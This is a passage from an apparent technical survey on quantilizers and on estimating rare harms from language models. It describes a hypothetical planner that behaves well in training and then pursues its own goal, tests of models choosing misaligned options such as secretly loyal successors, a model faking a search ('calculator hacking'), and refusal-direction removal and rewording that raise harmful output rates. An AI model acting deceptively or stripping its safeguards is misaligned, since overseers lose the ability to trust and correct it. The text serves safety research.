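Evan Hubinger thought most of the danger came from the ways ordinary neural network training differs from Bayesian updating. Training usually produces a single network, and similarly trained networks tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Rohin Shah defended the result as a partial solution to a real problem, since Bayesian updating can also select a model with aims of its own. Nobody has found a practical approximation to the imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that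 a group of networks might be a step toward one, but are reluctant to rely on it where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant possibilities.

### Is imitation without selection safe?

Some researchers think that an advanced imitator could be dangerous even at q = 1. Cohen and Hutter (2025) dispute six arguments for this view in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that an advanced imitator should imitate humans well, and that one that took control and let humanity die out would be imitating them very badly. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would accept human extinction.

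Three of the arguments they reject concern how a model might depart from its data:

- David Krueger suggested that "accomplish X" may be a simpler explanation of some human actions than "accomplish X as a human would", so an imitator might pursue X in extreme ways. Cohen and Hutter answer that it has to explain all its data, and that even very careful human work is easy to tell from taking over the world to make sure of a result.
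- Gwern Branwen wrote a story in which a model comes to believe that it is living through the origin of a superintelligence and acts accordingly. They answer that human authors can describe a takeover in a story but can't write a plan that would work in reality, so neither would a model that imitates them.
- Hubinger and colleagues raised the possibility of a planner inside the network that behaves well during training to avoid being changed, then pursues its own goal. Cohen and Hutter answer that another part of the network would have to compute what a human would do, and the planner's only job during training would be to approve the result. Training should therefore replace the planner with something more useful. They concede that this isn't a knockdown argument and that it depends on the network's design.

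A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum agreed with Cohen and Hutter's conclusion but objected to their main argument. As with the survival argument, people may not have taken over the world only because they lacked the power. Another commenter replied that few people want that much power, and that good imitators would share their restraint. The first said it would be surprising if fewer than 10% of people would take $10 trillion without broad consent, given the chance. If that is roughly right, even a perfect imitator would have a harm rate of about one in ten when it had such a chance, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could be certain to cause the harm.

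Even if Cohen and Hutter are right about imitation, their argument doesn't justify a small q. It relies on a good imitator being hard to tell from a human. An imitator that does something catastrophic once in a million decisions would pass almost any test meant to tell it from a human, but a quantilizer built on it with q = 0.01 could do the same thing once in ten thousand. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with agents that plan over the long term to be as competent as possible, and they consider such agents a serious extinction risk. A quantilizer falls between the two and becomes more like the planning agents as q shrinks.

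### Pretrained models as base distributions

The most capable imitators available are pretrained language models, which are trained to predict text, with no training on preferences or rewards. Unlike the imitators above, they imitate millions of authors, including criminals, novelists and people pretending to be someone else, whereas the safety case for a human base distribution usually concerns one vetted person or profession.

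Text is also a distorted record of what people do. A newspaper reports on the building where someone disabled the fire alarms and people died, but not on the thousands of buildings where nobody touched the alarms. Company manuals have the opposite bias. A model could predict all of this text perfectly and still give the wrong probability that a manager would disable the alarms.

The prompt also changes the base distribution. The same model has a different distribution when asked for a careful accountant's next step than when given the opening line of a crime novel. Sampling settings change it too. For example, a lower temperature makes likely words even more likely. Each combination of prompt and settings therefore needs its own κ, so a designer has to fix both before measuring the harm rate and measure it again after changing either.

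In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied something close to this base distribution. Their *alignment prior* is the distribution over aligned and misaligned behavior that a pretrained model draws from when it is told to act as a particular persona. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary web text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which described AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

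They then put 4,174 scenarios to each model in the role of an AI assistant, with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one scenario, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to its own. Each question appeared in eight formats, to reduce the effects of wording and the order of the answers. Tice and colleagues drew 2,671 questions from articles and similar sources, and based the synthetic documents on these. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option:

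| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI-related text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones, and that it also worked on the textbook questions. Adding bad examples made a small difference on the article questions and none on the others. Good examples were effective even when added only in the last 1% of training. So two pretrained models of the same size can have very different harm rates because of a small part of their data, and a κ measured for one can't be used for the other.

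These percentages aren't the harm rates a quantilizer needs. A model that picked answers at random would score 50%, so the 45% may partly reflect confusion in a small model. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that two-option questions are simplistic and that they trained each model only once. The test also supplies the misaligned option, and a model that picks it when offered might seldom produce it unprompted. Still, if 6% of a model's actions were harmful, any quantilizer with q at or below 0.06 could do harm every time.

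Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tested free text instead. A pretrained model continues text and doesn't reliably answer requests, so they gave it the beginnings of harmful texts to complete. On their safety benchmarks, attempts to get harmful text succeeded 38.8% of the time with a standard model and 8.4% with one they had trained for safety from the start. For the safer model, they used a classifier to filter 600 billion tokens of web text for harmful material. They rewrote some of that material to explain its context and dangers, and turned some into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request. They also tagged unsafe passages so that the model could avoid text likely to lead to one.

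Several of the same researchers used the completion test again in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026). Such tests need a careful definition of harm. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) distinguishes failing to refuse a harmful request from complying with it, because a model may neither refuse nor comply and instead produce something irrelevant or incoherent. Pretrained models often ramble, so counting every failure to refuse as harm would overstate their harm rate. *Beyond Safe Data* also used a pretrained model, Qwen2-72B, to write unsafe continuations for its tests, which shows how readily pretrained models can produce harmful text.

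These prompts are meant to elicit harmful responses, and an agent in ordinary use would see few of them. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is like this, and the model responds harmfully to 8.4% of them and to no other prompts. Its overall harm rate is then about one in 120,000. A quantilizer that applies q = 0.01 to its response, but can't choose its prompts, might respond harmfully to every dangerous prompt, which is one in 10,000 overall. That would use up the entire risk budget in the earlier examples. The assumption that ordinary prompts lead to no harm would also need separate evidence.

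Tests of this size couldn't supply that evidence. If a model chose the aligned option in all 4,174 of Tice and colleagues' scenarios, the rule of three would put its harm rate on similar questions below about one in 1,400. That bound is still far above one in a million, and lowering it would take more scenarios, each needing a reliable judgment of whether the response was harmful.

### When the prediction is too good

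A very accurate imitator creates a different problem because it may leave the quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. Suppose a model imitates the office manager so accurately that it assigns a probability of 0.999 to turning down the heating today. At q = 0.5, the quantilizer turns down the heating at least 99.8% of the time. At q = 0.01, it still does so at least 90% of the time. It can avoid this action entirely only if q is 0.001 or less, and then it draws only from the actions that share the remaining 0.001 of probability.

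Some of that remainder may reflect real uncertainty about the manager, but some of it is the model's error. If the manager was certain to turn down the heating, all of it is error, and ε is 0.001. The quantilizer then differs from the manager only when it does something the manager would never have done. A smaller q makes this happen more often without adding any alternatives a human would choose.

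Long actions may not avoid the problem. Nobody can predict every word of a manager's plan, but most of that variety may be in the wording. A thousand versions of a memo that all recommend turning down the heating give a quantilizer nothing useful to select, unless its proxy utility happens to reward some feature of the wording.

The designer can restore some variety by giving the imitator less information. If the imitator has to predict what a randomly chosen office manager would do, rather than what a particular manager would do on a particular day, different managers' choices provide the alternatives. The base distribution in the office example was of this kind. Its harm rate is the average over all the managers in the group, including the one in a hundred who would switch off the fire alarms, so the designer loses the benefit of having chosen a careful person.

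Another approach is for the imitator to predict what the manager would do in slightly different circumstances, such as if the options appeared in a different order, the manager had just heard a random word, or the room were a little colder. People miss many options because they don't think of them, and small changes like these might bring those options to mind. But a change can also make a decision worse if it falsifies information the decision depends on. For example, an operator who sees a false pressure reading may open the wrong valve. People's ordinary harm rate doesn't bound the harm rate under these changes, because nobody has recorded how people act on false information of this kind.

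The designer could also ask people to list ten options and pick one at random. This produces human alternatives, but the designer can learn little about the options people would list and reject from a record of the ones they chose. For example, a manager who has never switched off the fire alarms might still list doing so as a tenth option.

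## Can harms too rare to sample be estimated?

Measuring a harm rate of one in a million by direct sampling takes about ten million outputs. About ten of them will be harmful, so the estimate will have a standard error of about 30% of the harm rate.

But designers can run a model millions of times, restart it mid-reply, alter its internals, and calculate the exact probability of anything it writes, none of which they can do with an office manager. Engineers and financial analysts have long used this kind of control over their simulations to estimate the chance of rare failures. Since 2024, researchers have adapted three of their techniques to language models: importance sampling, extreme value forecasting and subset simulation.

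### Replaying real conversations

The harm rate depends on the situations a model will face, so the most realistic tests reuse situations that have already come up. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took conversations that users had with one model, cut each off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. Automated graders then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series releases and compared the forecast rates of misbehavior with the rates after release.

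OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports forecasts that were off by a median factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model does arithmetic with a browser tool while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the rate after release was 35.2. A designer who had used that forecast as κ could have exceeded the risk budget 21-fold.

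Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live system. More conversations wouldn't have corrected these errors, and a confidence interval wouldn't have revealed them, because it accounts only for random sampling variation.

OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Each test covers only a single reply, while κ usually has to cover a whole run.

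For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest importance sampling, which means oversampling the cases where misbehavior is likely and correcting for the bias.

### Importance sampling

Let h(x) be 1 if output x is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The harm rate p is the sum of γ(x)·h(x) over all outputs. Importance sampling draws n outputs from a different distribution G, called the *proposal*, in which harm is more common. It then weights each harmful output by the density ratio between γ and G:

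p = Σ G(x)·[γ(x)/G(x)]·h(x) ≈ (1/n) · Σ [γ(xᵢ)/G(xᵢ)]·h(xᵢ).

The first sum runs over all possible outputs, and the second over the n outputs drawn. G cancels out of the first sum, so the estimate is right on average as long as G can produce every harmful output that γ can.

Suppose a model of an office manager would switch off the fire alarms one time in a million, and the designer builds a proposal distribution in which this happens one time in ten. Among 1,000 draws from the proposal, about 100 switch off the alarms. Each of these has a weight of 0.000001/0.1 = 0.00001, so the estimate is 100 × 0.00001/1,000, or one in a million, with a standard error of about 10%. Direct sampling would need about 110 million draws to reach the same precision.

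The best possible proposal is γ restricted to its harmful outputs. Every weight then equals p, so a single draw gives p exactly. (A quantilizer with q = p would sample from the same distribution if the harmful outputs ranked highest.) Building this proposal requires already knowing p and every harmful output, so researchers try to approximate it.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled from a version of the model they had made less safe. They compared the model's internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it reads, on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction tied to refusing. Partly removing that direction made the model comply more often. To keep the importance weights from becoming extreme, they could also blend the altered model's predictions with the original's, or switch back to the original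 after the first few tokens.

They first sampled directly, to see how much single-answer tests miss. They gave 313 harmful queries to five safety-trained models and drew 10,000 answers to each query. They also took one "greedy" answer, generated by always choosing the most likely next token. Another model judged which answers were harmful.

| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
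|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With few samples per query, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per query the order reversed. A designer who compared possible base distributions by sampling one answer per prompt could therefore choose the worse one.

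Importance sampling matched the direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 were enough to estimate a harm probability of around one in ten thousand. The direct estimates used 10,000 samples, which is too few to confirm the importance sampling estimates for much rarer harms.

Angell and colleagues then had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the queries in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For a query about how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, the most dangerous rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from 1.4 in ten million to 1.4 in a thousand for Llama-3.1-8B, and from zero to 14% for Qwen2.5-7B. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the effect, but direct sampling on 100 of the queries confirmed the pattern. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer in 100 tries to 11% of the original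 queries and 61% of their most dangerous rewordings.

Even a change of wording can therefore call for a new κ. The estimate of zero also shows the risk of treating estimates as bounds. It means only that no harmful answer appeared among the samples, but if κ were set to 0, the budget rule would permit any q, however small.

### When the proposal misses a kind of harm

Suppose the office model would also disconnect the sprinkler pump nine times in a million, which brings its harm rate to ten in a million. The designer made the proposal from examples of people tampering with alarms, and it disconnects the pump only one time in a million. The pump never comes up in 999 out of 1,000 experiments with 1,000 draws each. The estimate is then about one in a million, a tenth of the true rate, yet its standard error appears to be only about 10%. In the remaining experiment, one draw with a weight of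 9 raises the estimate to nearly 1%, about 900 times too high. The average over all the experiments is correct, but a designer who runs only one will very likely get the low estimate.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this under-coverage. Their method trains a copy of the model to make the rare event more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. They strengthen the penalty when a few samples start to dominate the weights. Unlike Angell and colleagues' method, the training doesn't need examples of the event, but it does need a smooth score that points toward it.

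They tested it on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, using two models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. They chose events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, such as certain tokens appearing in the output. For events of that type with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even when training is included.

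Yang and colleagues also repeated their estimates to measure the error. With the smaller model, 128 samples per estimate, and events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of the estimates for a typical event fell within a factor of about 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude) of the truth. A designer could multiply an estimate by 16 to get something closer to an upper bound, but only if real harms behave like these test events. The appearance of a token is easy to check and train toward, but a plan that harms people can take many forms, and training may find only some of them.

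### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Extreme value theory is the statistics of maxima, such as the highest flood in a century. It shows that the tails of many distributions have one of a few standard shapes, so the largest values in a small sample can help predict those in a much larger one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used it to predict how dangerous the worst prompt in a large deployment would be. Their method has four steps:

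1. Take a sample of queries and measure the probability p that each one leads to the harmful behavior.
2. Give each query the score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, aψ + b, to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least that high.
4. Extend the line to the fraction 1/n. The forecast score of the riskiest query in n is then ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

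The line has a negative slope, so −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the one-in-100 query in a test has a harm probability of one in a million, and the one-in-1,000 query has one in ten thousand. On a base-10 scale, −log p has gone from 6 to 4, so each further step multiplies it by two thirds:

| Query | −log₁₀ p | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest in 100 (measured) | 6 | 0.0001% |
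| Riskiest in 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 0.01% |
| Riskiest in 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| Riskiest in 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| Riskiest in 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.19 | 6.5% |

Jones and colleagues tested this method on queries seeking instructions for 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all their settings for this test, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% underestimated the worst query's risk. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated it 72% of the time.

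A forecast that is too low a third of the time is respectable, but a designer with a risk budget of one in ten thousand needs a κ that is too low less often. Most of the experiments also measured only the probability of one harmful sentence, because that takes little computation. A κ obtained this way would leave out every other wording of the same instructions. The forecasts remained accurate in a smaller test that sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword.

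A quantilizer's designer also needs the average harm over all queries, which can't be read directly from the worst query. In the example above, if the curve held throughout, the average would be about 1.3 in a million. Over 90% of it would come from queries riskier than the one-in-1,000 level, and a test of 1,000 queries contains about one of those. Nearly all of κ would therefore come from the extrapolation. If the measured risk at that level were wrong by a factor of three, κ would change by a factor of about four.

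Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, though they warn that users may change their queries as they learn what a model can do. They checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude.

Angell and colleagues make a related forecast without fitting a curve. If F(τ) is the fraction of test queries whose risk is at most τ, the probability that at least one of n new queries has a risk above τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. This worked well when they used 30% of their reworded queries to predict the other 70%. But when τ is above every risk in the test, F(τ) is 1 and the forecast is zero, so the formula can't be used to estimate the chance of a query riskier than any already measured.

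Another kind of extrapolation starts from a less safe version of the model. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, blended the predictions of the small model Qwen 3 4B with those of a copy whose tendency to refuse had been removed. As they increased the original's share in the blend, the logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly linearly. They fitted a line where compliance was below 50% but still common enough to measure, then extended it to the unblended original.

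Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on prompts that the original model had refused 100 times in a row. The method had to identify which of these prompts the model would answer at least once in 100,000 tries. It did as well as direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer sampled responses, and it beat importance sampling. This is useful for finding dangerous prompts, but the test measures only how well a method ranks prompts, so a method that put every rate ten times too low would get the same score. Pernice and Aranguri also note that the straight line is only an observed pattern and may not hold elsewhere.

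### Subset simulation

Subset simulation comes from structural engineering, and it reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. It needs a severity score, such as the number of tokens in a reply. If F is the target event, and F₁, F₂ and so on are events of increasing severity that each contain the next, then

P(F) = P(F₁) · P(F₂ | F₁) · … · P(F | Fₘ₋₁).

Six factors of 0.1 multiply to one in a million, and a factor of 0.1 is easy to measure. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied this to prompts in a system called RARETRAP. It works as follows:

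1. Draw 1,000 prompts at random and score the model's replies.
2. Set a threshold that the most severe tenth of the replies reach, and keep those 100 prompts.
3. Make small random changes to the kept prompts, rejecting any that take the reply back below the threshold, until there are 1,000 prompts again.
4. Repeat with a higher threshold each time, until at least a tenth of the replies reach the target.

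If this takes m sets of N prompts, and n_F of the last set reach the target, the estimate is

0.1^(m−1) · n_F/N.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the target was a reply of at least 20,000 tokens. The thresholds rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118, and about a third of the fourth set of replies reached the target. The estimated probability was therefore 0.1³ × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. The estimate used 3,700 replies, and direct sampling with the same number would have found about one reply that long.

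Eshra and colleagues tested their method on ten open models, plus GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It uses only a model's replies, so it works on models whose internals are secret. In the four cases they checked against direct sampling, the average of five runs agreed with the sampled result. They make no claim about the method's accuracy at much lower probabilities.

These figures have limited meaning for κ because RARETRAP's prompts are mostly unlike anything a user would write. The method makes each prompt by turning a list of random numbers into 40 tokens, and Claude's provider blocked 73% of the initial prompts. The method also takes its vocabulary from a second model, and changing that model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. For Qwen3.8-27B, the estimated rate of extremely repetitive output was 5% with one vocabulary source and 0.09% with another. Eshra and colleagues say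 that their probabilities don't estimate how often a behavior would occur in deployment.

The severity score is a deeper problem, because many harms have no intermediate stage for it to measure. A reply must pass 8,000 tokens to reach 20,000, but a plan to switch off the fire alarms may look completely ordinary until the line that does it. If the plans that lead to harm aren't among the most severe tenth at the first threshold, the method discards them and underestimates the harm rate.

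*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea within a single reply. The method generates many replies at once and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished replies by how likely they seem to end in harm. It copies replies in the small groups, drops some from the large ones, and adjusts the replies' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The final estimate is the total weight of the harmful replies.

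All the text comes from the original model, and Liu, Didier and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however one forms the groups. A designer who later changes the definition of harm can reuse the same replies, whereas a proposal built for the old definition may miss harms under the new one. But as with the sprinkler pump, an estimate that is right on average can still be too low in most runs. This can happen here if the grouping favors the wrong texts.

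Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, search for rare events by repeatedly editing a finished reply and accepting or rejecting each edit. When Yang and colleagues tried this method on events with known probabilities below about one in 100,000, it found none of them. They attribute this to the method's small edits, which make it hard to reach harmful texts that differ greatly from the ones it has already visited.

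### Estimating a harm without an example of it

Some researchers wanted to avoid searching for harmful outputs altogether. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes examining the network's internal structure instead. Suppose a catastrophic action requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active one time in 100. If they are independent, the probability is (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰, and nobody has to find an input that activates all 20. (If they tend to occur together, the true figure could be as high as one in 100.)

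The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the example of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output. The probability of that output is still easy to estimate by treating the function's outputs as random.

In the center's first experiment, the best estimates came from importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare output. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, gave random inputs to models with one, two or four layers and estimated how often a particular token would be rated most likely. They used about four billion runs to find the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000, but allowed the estimators only about 65,000 runs. One estimator split the network's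 activations into two parts, treated the parts as independent, and recombined n samples into n² artificial ones. It did better than direct sampling but worse than importance sampling.

In later work, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses the single-token problem with a new estimator that works on the last layer's activations. Angell et al., Yang et al., and Dorman et al. study whole replies, using methods that have to find examples.

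Structural estimates would be the most useful kind for a quantilizer's designer, because they might cover harms that no search finds. But the theory behind them assumes a detector that recognizes catastrophic actions, and the Alignment Research Center says it doesn't yet know how to build one.

### Named harms and all the others

A designer could combine these methods by drawing situations from real conversations, where they occur in the right proportions, and using importance sampling to estimate the harm rate in each. The overall harm rate is Σ P(s)·p(s), where P(s) is how often situation s comes up in use and p(s) is the model's harm rate in that situation. For conversations with several turns, Angell and colleagues would multiply the density ratios across turns and simulate the user's side. That product varies more with every turn, so long conversations need many more samples.

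Even so, the result would cover only harms the designer has named. Probabilities add up to 1, so a proposal that makes some outputs likelier than they are under γ must make others less likely, and it is worse than direct sampling at finding any unexpected harm among those others. No proposal can therefore beat direct sampling for every possible harm, and the savings in samples come entirely from knowing in advance what the harm looks like.

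Blending γ into the proposal gives some protection against missing unexpected harms. If half of the draws come from γ, the search for these harms is at least half as efficient as direct sampling. But Angell and colleagues blend the two models token by token, which gives a much weaker guarantee. With an even blend over the first 20 tokens, an output could be up to about a million (2²⁰) times less likely under the proposal than under γ.

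The designer therefore needs two bounds, which add up to κ. The first covers the named harms. If importance sampling estimates their rate at one in ten million, a 16-fold margin raises the bound to 1.6 in a million. But that margin failed in about 5% of the recorded cases, far more than the allowed one in ten thousand, so the designer would need a wider margin and many more repetitions to justify it.

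The second bound covers all other harms, and it has to come from counting, as it did for people. If a million replies contain no unexpected harm, q still can't go below about 0.13, even if the named harms have a probability of zero. The count also has to be reliable. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, it will wrongly flag about 100 of the million, and people will have to check each one.

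## How do unknown tail harms undermine the bound?

Counting harmful outputs can bound how often harm happens, but the base cost also depends on how bad each harm is, and one very large harm can outweigh all the recorded harms combined. A *tail harm* is so rare that the available data probably doesn't include it, yet large enough to matter to the expected cost.

### A harm the sample misses

Suppose a designer draws 10,000 actions from a base distribution γ and finds an average cost of 0.02. If the designer uses that average as κ and sets q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected cost should be at most 0.02/0.01 = 2. But if one action in 100,000 does harm of size 1,000,000, it adds 10 to the base cost, and the true limit is 10.02/0.01 = 1,002. The designer probably won't know, because the chance that none of the 10,000 draws includes such an action is (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000, or about 90%.

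As with the sprinkler pump, the standard error doesn't show that the sample missed the harm. A sample that did include the harm would lead the designer to overestimate the base cost, because one case in 10,000 draws raises the average to about 100, ten times the true value.

The limit of 1,002 is a worst case. If the harmful action ranks in the top 1% on proxy utility, the quantilizer takes it one time in a thousand, which adds 1,000 to its expected cost. If the action ranks lower, the quantilizer never takes it. But a designer who doesn't know the action exists can't check where it ranks.

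With 300,000 draws, the designer would have a 95% chance of seeing this harm at least once. A harm ten times as large and a tenth as likely would also add 10 to the base distribution's expected harm, but the designer would need 3 million draws for the same chance of seeing it.

### Why no sample is large enough

This problem has no purely statistical solution. Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that without some restriction on the distribution, no sample gives a valid and informative confidence interval for an average. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, applies this result to upper bounds on quantities that are never negative, such as the costs here.

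*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives a short proof, which applies to costs as follows. Suppose a method computes an upper bound on the base cost from any n observed costs, and the bound is correct at least 95% of the time for every distribution with a finite average.

1. Take any base distribution and any number M greater than its base cost.
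2. Mix in a tiny probability ε of a harm just large enough to raise the base cost to M.
3. A sample of n actions from the altered distribution includes the new harm with probability at most nε. Otherwise it looks exactly like a sample from the original.
4. The method must return at least M on 95% of samples from the altered distribution. It must therefore do so on at least 95% − nε of samples from the original.
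5. Since ε can be as small as one likes, provided the harm is large enough, the method must return at least M on 95% of samples from the original.

M could be any number, so the method has to return infinity at least 95% of the time, even for a base distribution that never does harm. A method that gives finite answers more than 5% of the time will be wrong too often for some other distribution. The theorem also holds if we decide after each observation whether to collect more data.

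A lower bound on average harm doesn't require knowing how large the harms can get. In *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, Zhu and Duchi (2026) construct tests that can show that the average of a non-negative quantity exceeds a given number, without assuming any limit on its values. A sample alone can therefore show that a base distribution is too dangerous to use, but not that it is safe enough.

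An upper bound is also possible under a weaker assumption than a cap on cost. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) uses a known limit on the variance or a similar quantity. In the example, the variance is about 10 million. A designer who knew this could apply Cantelli's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to fall below the true mean, and get a valid 95% bound of about 138, which is finite but 14 times the true base cost. But nearly all of the variance comes from the harm that the sample missed, so the designer could not defend the figure of 10 million without already knowing about that harm or something equivalent.

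### Harms with no typical size

The proof above assumes that the base cost is finite, but for some kinds of harm, the models that best fit the data have an infinite average. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, review losses that follow a power law, in which the probability of a loss greater than x falls roughly as x^(−α). Such distributions are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve.

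If α is 1, losses ten times as large are ten times as rare. Each tenfold range of sizes (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on) then adds the same amount to the expected loss. There is no last range, so the total is infinite. If α is less than 1, each range adds more than the one before. Chen and Wang collect estimates of α from many fields:

| Type of loss | Estimated α |
|---|---|
| Nuclear power accidents | 0.6–0.7 |
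| Cyber incidents | 0.6–0.7 |
| Cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta | about 0.85 |
| Earthquakes | 0.6–1.5 |
| Operational losses at banks, by line of business | 0.7–1.2 |

Studies of deaths in major earthquakes and pandemics have also found values below 1.

At α = 0.65, a loss ten times as large is only about 4.5 times as rare, so each tenfold range of losses adds about 2.2 times as much to the expected loss as the range below it. The sample average does not converge as data accumulate, because new records keep including losses far larger than all the earlier ones. Collecting a hundred times as many records typically raises the average about twelvefold.

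If the harms of a base distribution follow such a law, its expected harm is infinite, and so is the bound κ/q for every q, including q = 1. The theorem is still true, but it no longer limits the quantilizer's expected harm.

Real losses have limits because there are only so much money and so many people. Chen and Wang accept this but defend models with infinite averages because they often fit the data better than the alternatives. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) adds that nobody can be certain a real dataset comes from such a model, and mentions the common practice of cutting off the distribution at some level.

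The average loss then depends on where one caps the losses. Suppose the smallest loss is 1 and α is 0.65. If every loss above a billion counts as a billion, the average is about 4,000. If the cap is a trillion, the average is about 45,000. A record of 10,000 losses would contain one above a billion only 1.4% of the time, so the designer could almost never tell from the record which cap is right and has to get it from another source.

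### What a cap on harm buys

If no action can cost more than C, a clean record does bound the base cost. By the rule of three, n harmless draws put the probability of harm below about 3/n at 95% confidence. Each harm costs at most C, so the base cost is at most

3C/n.

With C = 1,000,000 and 10,000 harmless draws, κ is 300, and the limit for a 0.01-quantilizer is 30,000. The bound is valid but very loose, because the designer has to allow for the maximal harm occurring as often as is consistent with seeing no harm in the sample. Justifying the original κ of 0.02 would take 150 million harmless draws.

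Better statistics can't give a bound below 3C/n after a clean record. Suppose a method did. Harms of size C could then occur slightly less often than 3/n, but often enough that the base cost exceeds the method's bound. Clean records would appear more than 5% of the time, and the method would be wrong each time.

Methods for bounded data differ in quality. In the example above, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool that Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates use, gives about 13,600 instead of 300. *Finite sample nonparametric inference and large sample efficiency* (Romano and Wolf, 2000) studies how efficient a valid interval can be. *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (2026) proves that Gaffke's interval, which improves on Hoeffding's, is as narrow as any valid interval can be for large samples, in three senses. But the floor of 3C/n applies to Gaffke's method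 too.

So C matters as much as n, and a designer can often lower C by restricting what the agent can do. The cap holds only if it covers every way the agent could do damage. An agent that buys office supplies from a $10,000 account can't spend more than that, but it could still order a dangerous chemical or sign a contract that makes the company liable for far more.

Even experts with good theories get such limits wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, which its designers expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons but which yielded 15. Their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one fisherman died. A designer who had set C at 8 megatons, the top of the predicted range, would have been off by nearly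 a factor of two, even though the stakes were known to be high and the physics was well studied.

A designer can also cap the measured harm instead of the actual harm, by counting every harm above some size as if it were that size. If the designer in the first example sets this cap at 1,000, the unseen harm adds only 0.01 to the base distribution's measured expected harm, and κ = 0.03 is correct for the capped measure. The quantilizer's expected harm is then at most 3 by this measure, but its true expected harm can still be about 1,000.

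### A separate budget for each severity

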